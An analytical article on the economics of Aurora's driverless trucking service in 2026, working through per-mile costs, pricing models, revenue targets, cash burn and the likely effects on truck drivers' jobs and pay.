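Hours-of-service rules are not the main reason trucks spend so much time parked. A truck that covers 85,991 miles a year at 60 miles per hour is driven for about 1,430 hours, or less than 28 hours a week. A driver who did no other work and took a 34-hour restart every week could legally drive about 70 hours a week.

ATRI's average includes trucks on short routes, so long-haul trucks drive more miles than the average. Maday, Aurora's finance chief, said a typical truck drives 100,000 to 125,000 miles a year, according to MarketBeat. Even 125,000 miles a year is only 40 hours of driving a week. The rest of the time, the truck is waiting at a dock or for its next load, or the driver is at home.

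A driverless truck can keep running when a human driver would need to sleep or go home for the weekend, but it still needs freight to haul and waits just as long at a slow dock. In 2025 carriers left an average of 10 percent of their trucks without drivers, and ATRI reported that a significant number of trucks stayed parked for lack of freight. A carrier short of freight has little use for a truck that can run around the clock, unless the truck is cheap enough to win freight from competitors.

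### Two ways to buy the driving

Aurora began with Transportation as a Service, hauling customers' freight in its own trucks. From 2027 it wants most customers to switch to Driver as a Service, in which the carrier owns the truck and pays Aurora per mile for the driving. In Aurora's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Maday put the price at "$2-plus" per mile for Transportation as a Service and "$0.85 plus" per mile for Driver as a Service.

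An average driver costs a carrier $1.028 per mile. Replacing that driver with the Aurora Driver at 85 cents per mile would save 17.8 cents per mile, or $178 on the 1,000-mile trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix, which is about 8 percent of the trip's cost.

| 1,000 miles, Fort Worth to Phoenix | Who owns the truck | Cost to the carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Solo driver at average cost | The carrier | $2,336 |
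| Driver as a Service at $0.85 | The carrier | $2,158 |
| Transportation as a Service at $2.00 | Aurora | $2,000 |

The saving depends on what the carrier pays its drivers now. Truckload fleets of 101 to 250 trucks paid average wages of only 72.5 cents per mile, according to FreightWaves' *Trucking costs outpaced consumer inflation in ’25*. If their benefits match the industry average of 21 cents, their drivers cost 93.5 cents and the saving falls to 8.5 cents. If the "plus" in Aurora's price brought it to 95 cents per mile, such a carrier would lose money by switching, unless it saved elsewhere.

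Maday estimated that carriers would save another 15 cents per mile on recruiting, training, turnover and workers' compensation. He also said the driverless trucks were about 15 percent more fuel-efficient, which would save 7 cents per mile at average fuel costs. Altogether, the company's case comes to about 40 cents per mile in savings, more than half of which its own finance chief estimated. Carriers can check the fuel saving more easily, and they may be able to get some of it without Aurora by having their human drivers cruise at 65 mph too.

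At these prices, Transportation as a Service looks like the better deal for customers, yet Aurora expects them to leave it. This is partly because $2 per mile is a minimum, and partly because a carrier keeps the benefit of extra miles and lower fuel use only if it owns the truck. With the claimed fuel saving and the full 16 cents off the cost of the truck, a carrier that owns its truck would see its cost fall to about $1.93 per mile.

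Aurora has a stronger reason to want the change. An average carrier spends $1.31 per mile on everything except the driver. If Aurora's other costs are similar, hauling freight at $2 per mile leaves it 69 cents per mile for the driving system and its support staff. Driver as a Service brings in 85 cents per mile, and the customer pays for the truck, fuel and tires. Urmson told investors that margins would be lower on the trucks Aurora owns. Trucking Dive reported that TD Cowen's analysts also described the newer model as more lucrative.

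### What the $80 million target assumes

Aurora expects 200 trucks at the end of 2026 to bring in revenue at a yearly rate of about $80 million, or $400,000 per truck. At $2 per mile, each truck would have to drive 200,000 miles a year, which is 2.3 times ATRI's average and 1.6 to 2 times Maday's figure for a typical truck.

The target is less demanding than it sounds. Each truck would have to cover about 3,850 miles a week, or nearly four one-way trips between Fort Worth and Phoenix. At 60 miles per hour that takes 64 hours, which one tireless driver could legally drive. The driverless trucks that Aurora ran for Werner in the spring averaged more than 4,000 miles a week. Meeting the target would require 200 trucks to work as steadily as a few did for one customer, but they would not have to run day and night.

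Empty trips increase the mileage a truck needs to earn its $400,000. If customers pay only for loaded miles and 15 percent of a truck's miles are empty, it has to drive 235,000 miles a year, or about 4,500 a week. If Aurora found no freight in Phoenix and the truck had to come back empty, the company would earn $2,000 for 2,000 miles of driving. ATRI reported that the share of empty miles stayed high across the industry in 2025. Aurora could reduce the mileage it needs by charging more than $2 a mile.

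### Against a team

Team drivers can already make the trip to Phoenix in about 15 hours, so a driverless truck has no speed advantage over them. Whether the driverless truck is cheaper depends on how carriers pay the team.

If a team's truck drives twice as far as a solo driver's and each team member earns what a solo driver earns, the driver cost per mile is the same, $1.028. Carriers usually have to pay more than that to get two people to share a cab and sleep in it while it moves. At 85 cents per mile, the Aurora Driver would therefore save 18 cents per mile compared with a team, plus whatever extra the carrier pays the team. But the carrier wouldn't gain from better use of the truck, because the team was already using it well.

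Two-driver teams may still get more miles out of a truck than Aurora does. Two drivers with 70 legal hours each could cover 8,400 miles in a week at 60 miles per hour. No team does that every week, because freight has to be loaded and drivers go home. Still, the 4,000 miles that Aurora reported for its Werner trucks is less than half of that total, and few team drivers would consider it high.

Urgent freight is probably the best market for the Phoenix lane, because shippers that now pay extra for a two-driver team could get the same speed for less than the price of a solo driver. Shippers whose freight can wait until morning should care only about the price.

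### What replaces the driver's pay

A driverless truck needs people and equipment that an ordinary truck does not. Aurora hasn't published what most of them cost per mile, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of which costs matter.

Every $100,000 spent on a hardware kit that lasts the planned million miles adds 10 cents per mile. If the kit lasted half as long, the same spending would add 20 cents. Maday told investors that small increases in component prices would not materially affect the margin, which is right if the kits last as long as Aurora intends.

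The cost of remote support depends on how many trucks each specialist oversees, which Aurora has not disclosed. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about four full-time workers. If each worker costs $80,000 a year (an assumption, not Aurora's figure) and each truck drives 200,000 miles a year, support costs 16 cents per mile with 10 trucks per desk and about 3 cents with 50. The difference is almost three-quarters of the carrier's total saving on an average driver. On the July call, Urmson said only that the trends in remote and roadside support were positive.

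A specialist who rides in the back would be far more expensive. At $30 an hour, a 15-hour trip to Phoenix would cost $450 in wages, or 45 cents per mile, which is more than half the price of Driver as a Service. Aurora can afford this on a few long trips while the service is new, but the business would not be viable if every truck carried a specialist.

Handing over trailers at a terminal also reduces the saving. ATRI's hourly and per-mile figures for carriers that combine small shipments imply an average speed of about 46 miles per hour. At that speed, an average truck with its driver costs $107 an hour. The $178 saved on the highway therefore covers only an hour and 40 minutes of extra work at the two ends of the trip, such as fetching the trailer from Aurora's terminal. Aurora also has to pay for the terminals. These costs are the best argument for its plan to drive to customers' sites,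 which it expected to produce most of its 2026 revenue.

Insurance costs might fall. Fleets of more than 1,000 trucks spent 7.6 cents per mile on premiums, 5.4 cents on losses they paid themselves and 3.6 cents on litigation, so halving these costs would save about 8 cents per mile. Aurora insures the trucks it runs, and Maday said it gets "really good rates" because of the system's safety performance, but conceded that the record is limited. Under Driver as a Service, Aurora would insure the driving system and the carrier would insure the rest, and one serious crash could change the price for both.

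### Money in and money out

In the second quarter of 2026, Aurora had revenue of $2 million and an operating loss of $266 million. Its net loss was $270 million, up from $201 million a year earlier, Transport Topics reported. Excluding stock-based pay, Aurora spent $7 million on hauling freight, or $3.50 for every dollar of revenue, and $164 million on research and development.

A loss on each load is normal for a service with so few trucks. Aurora aimed to break even on hauling by the end of 2026, at the rate it would then be operating. With 200 trucks each earning $400,000, its direct costs could not exceed $400,000 per truck.

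But breaking even on hauling doesn't cover the engineers or office staff, who cost about $200 million in that quarter, or $800 million a year at that rate. Under Driver as a Service, a truck driving 200,000 miles a year at 85 cents a mile would bring in $170,000. Aurora would need about 4,700 such trucks to cover those costs even if serving them cost nothing. If half of the revenue went to hardware and support, it would need about 9,500, so the 200 trucks matter mainly as evidence to help it sell thousands more.

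Aurora had nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and planned to use $190 million to $220 million per quarter on average in 2026. At that pace the money would last about six quarters, until around the end of 2027. In February, Aurora told shareholders that it had enough to reach positive free cash flow in 2028, when the business would bring in more cash than it uses. To get there, Aurora has to spend less, increase revenue quickly, or keep selling shares. It expected capital spending to drop in 2027 as customers began buying their own trucks, and it raised $215 million from new shares in the second quarter.

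Aurora was still optimistic in October, when it expected 2027 revenue to rise 150 percent from its late-2026 level, according to FleetOwner. Based on the $80 million rate, that would be about $200 million, far more than the $14 million to $16 million it had forecast for 2026 but only a quarter of what its engineers and office staff cost.

### The 500 trucks for Hirschbach

The largest order Aurora has announced was still a memorandum of understanding in July. Hirschbach signed it on April 30 to own and operate 500 trucks with the Aurora Driver. Trucking Dive reported that the carrier "will own" them, but Aurora told shareholders a week later that it expected to finalize a definitive agreement later in the year. It listed the timing of that agreement among the things that might not go to plan.

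On July 29, Urmson still called the deal a memorandum and said the two companies were clear on its core elements. Such a memorandum normally records what both sides intend and leaves the binding purchase to a later contract. Hirschbach expected to add the 500 trucks over 2027 and 2028. It already has a separate agreement to buy Transportation as a Service, which Aurora describes as a commitment.

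The memorandum still has some value as evidence because Hirschbach has used Aurora's trucks for years and knows what it would be buying. At 85 cents a mile and 200,000 miles per truck each year, 500 trucks would bring Aurora about $85 million a year, which is consistent with Aurora's description of the deal as worth "hundreds of millions of dollars" over several years. Aurora also planned to use the contract as a model for other carriers, so a delay would probably affect them too.

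If carriers are slow to buy, Aurora can keep running trucks itself. Maday said the company could support up to 500 trucks of its own. That would bring in more revenue per truck but tie up much more of Aurora's cash.

### How many drivers' work

The driverless service on the Phoenix lane is very unlikely to have put anyone out of work in its first months. Aurora's trucks had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles on all routes by the end of June 2026. A long-haul driver covers 100,000 to 125,000 miles a year, so that is about four years of work for one driver. A trucker also still worked as the observer on most of those trips.

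If each truck drove 200,000 miles, 200 trucks would do the work of 320 to 400 drivers, and Hirschbach's 500 would do the work of 800 to 1,000. These numbers are small for the industry but not for the drivers at a single carrier.

Aurora estimated that once the Phoenix and Laredo lanes had opened, it could serve truck traffic of more than 3.6 billion miles a year, the work of about 29,000 to 36,000 drivers. With California included, it projected a market of 60 billion miles by 2028, the work of 480,000 to 600,000 drivers. These figures cover all the freight Aurora could compete for, and nobody expects it to win all of that. But unless a company expects to win very little of its market, it can't consistently tell investors that the market is this large and tell drivers that the effect on them will be slight.

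Researchers made their main estimates of job losses before driverless trucks hauled freight commercially, so the forecasts are now dated. Viscelli (2018), in *Driverless?*, looked at which kinds of trucking involve long highway trips that software could take over while people drive the local ends. He estimated that about 294,000 long-distance jobs were at risk. Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, estimated 300,000 to 400,000. They noted that most truckers don't do long-haul work, and that drivers also secure loads, inspect equipment and deal with customers.

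*Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States* (Mohan and Vaishnav, 2022) estimates the effect of automation on drivers' hours instead of jobs. It uses federal survey data on 2017 shipments and assumes that trucks would drive themselves between hubs near highways, while people would drive the rest of each trip. Automation would affect up to 94 percent of long-haul drivers' hours if the trucks could run everywhere and in all weather, but about 10 percent if they could run only in the southern states where companies were testing them at the time.

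Aurora's operating domain in 2026 was much closer to the smaller figure, but it was already growing. The trucks could drive in rain by February, and Urmson told investors in July that Aurora hoped to add light snow and cold weather toward the end of the year. The hub assumption is also partly out of date, because Aurora now wants its trucks to drive to the customer's door.

### Would local jobs make up for it?

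Self-driving truck companies have long argued that cheaper long-haul freight will create work for local drivers. They expect more freight to move by truck, and every extra load will need someone to collect and deliver it. These jobs would let drivers sleep at home, which many of them want.

Suppose a load from Fort Worth to Phoenix takes 15 hours on the highway and an hour and a half of local driving at each end. A human driver would work 18 hours on it. If software drove the highway part, people would work only 3 hours, so carriers would have to haul six times as many loads to provide the same total hours of human work.

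Lower prices won't produce nearly that much growth. If carriers saved the full 40 cents per mile that Aurora's figures suggest and passed all of it on, prices would fall by about 17 percent. Freight might grow by a similar percentage, or somewhat more if trucks took loads from the railroads. Mohan and Vaishnav also concluded, partly from interviews with truckers and others in the industry, that growth in short-haul work was unlikely to make up for the lost long-haul hours.

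Aurora's plans weaken the argument further, because a truck that drives itself from one customer's yard to another needs no local driver at either end. The sand trucks in West Texas already work this way, and Aurora has told investors that this service is more valuable than hauling between terminals.

Some local jobs are much safer from automation. McLane's drivers deliver food to restaurants, which involves several stops and a lot of unloading, and no truck that Aurora plans to build can carry boxes into a kitchen. In a pilot that began in 2023, Aurora's supervised trucks hauled more than 1,400 loads between Dallas and Houston, and McLane's drivers took the goods on to customers. These drivers already did the local work, so the pilot shows that automation can leave existing local jobs in place, but not that it creates new ones.

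Driverless fleets will create other jobs for technicians, remote specialists and people to rescue stranded trucks, and Aurora has promised to pay for training through a program called Aurora Works. But there can't be enough of these jobs to replace the driving at similar pay. Carriers pay about $206,000 in drivers' wages and benefits for every 200,000 miles. Aurora proposes to charge $170,000 for the same distance, which has to cover its hardware and profit as well as everyone it employs.

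Economists can still reasonably expect the country as a whole to gain. *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking* (Waschik et al., 2021), a modeling study for the US Department of Transportation, found that cheaper freight would slightly raise total employment, and that slow adoption would let carriers shrink their long-haul workforce through ordinary turnover rather than layoffs. A 55-year-old trucker in El Paso would still benefit little from either effect if the new jobs are in another industry and another state.

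### Is there a shortage of drivers?

If carriers can't find enough drivers, a driverless truck does work that would otherwise go undone. The American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, has made this case for years and put the shortage at about 80,000 drivers in 2021.

Pay and employment figures for 2025 and early 2026 don't suggest a driver shortage. Employers short of workers normally raise pay, but drivers' pay rose more slowly than inflation in 2025 for the second year in a row. Average weekly wages passed $1,300 for the first time in January and February 2026, then fell in March and April even as carriers hired. Long-distance trucking still employed fewer people than in 2024 and far fewer than before the pandemic. ATRI attributed the slow pay growth partly to a weaker labor market, in which carriers compete less for drivers.

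According to the industry's own research body, an average of one truck in ten had nobody to drive it in 2025, and many of those trucks had no freight either. The figure therefore doesn't by itself show a shortage of drivers.

A driver shortage could return. Freight rates rose in early 2026, mostly because carriers had cut capacity rather than because customers were shipping more. If demand recovers, carriers will have to find drivers for the trucks they parked, and some will struggle.

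For decades, large long-haul carriers have struggled to keep drivers. Burks and Monaco (2019), in *Is the U.S. labor market for truck drivers broken?*, reported that turnover at large truckload carriers averaged 94 percent a year between 1995 and 2017. At that rate, a carrier with 1,000 drivers had to hire about 940 people a year to stay fully staffed. Many who left went to drive for someone else. The study found that the market for drivers works about as well as markets for similar jobs, with higher pay attracting more people. On that view, carriers could fill driving jobs by paying more or sending drivers home more often, though with margins below 1 percent, many could not afford to without raising their prices.

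High turnover also means that jobs can disappear without layoffs. A carrier that loses most of its long-haul drivers every year can replace a few hundred of them with software by hiring fewer new ones. People who would have taken those jobs the next year lose out, but layoff counts don't include them.

### What each side wants

Richard Stocking, Hirschbach's chief executive, calls driverless trucks "a quality-of-life investment for our people". He expects them to take the longer and less desirable routes and give drivers more flexibility. This is a serious argument, because the Phoenix trip keeps a solo driver away from home for a night each way, and long absences are one reason drivers quit. Hirschbach's long-haul drivers may well be better off if the company grows enough to give them shorter routes.

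An analyst asked Urmson in July whether carriers wanted to add capacity, get more use from their trucks or reduce what they pay drivers. Urmson said it was "much more the first two". Carriers may tell him that, but Aurora's pricing suggests that lower driver costs matter more. Maday presents Aurora's price of 85 cents per mile to investors as a discount on the roughly $1 per mile that a driver costs. Carriers also parked many trucks in 2025, which makes the case for getting more use from each truck weaker than the case for cheaper driving.

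Urmson also said on the call that carriers that don't use Aurora's product within five years "just won't be competitive in long haul". If he is right, drivers at those carriers are at greater risk of losing their jobs than Hirschbach's drivers.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association has long denied that there is a driver shortage. It blames turnover on low pay and on the hours drivers spend waiting at docks, often unpaid. Its members own their trucks, and many are still paying for them, so they could lose more than a wage. Suppose an owner-operator has average costs and, after paying them, earns the same $1.028 per mile as the average driver. If driverless trucks push the price of a haul from $2.336 per mile down to $2.00, that income falls to 69 cents per mile, a loss of about $34,000 over 100,000 miles. The trucker would not be counted in any estimate of displaced workers,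 because they would still have a job.

The Teamsters want a trained person in the cab of every heavy truck. The union backed California bills to require one, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2023 and 2024, and it is now suing over the state's new testing rules. On jobs, it argues that trucking is one of the few trades that pay a decent living without a college degree. At $1,300 a week, a driver makes about $67,600 a year. Teamsters drive regular overnight runs between freight terminals, which are among the best-paid jobs in trucking and some of the easiest to automate.

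Requiring a person in every cab would protect those jobs but eliminate nearly all the saving. A carrier would pay for both the driver and the Aurora Driver, about $1.88 per mile, and no carrier would do that just to reach Phoenix ten hours sooner when a team of drivers can already do it. The requirement would in effect keep driverless trucks out of long-haul freight. To get cheaper freight while limiting the harm to drivers, a state could instead tax driverless miles and spend the money on pensions and retraining. At 5 cents per mile, 200 trucks would raise $2 million a year. That is at least $5,000 for each of the 320 to 400 drivers whose work the trucks do, which would pay for a training course but not make up for the loss of a career.
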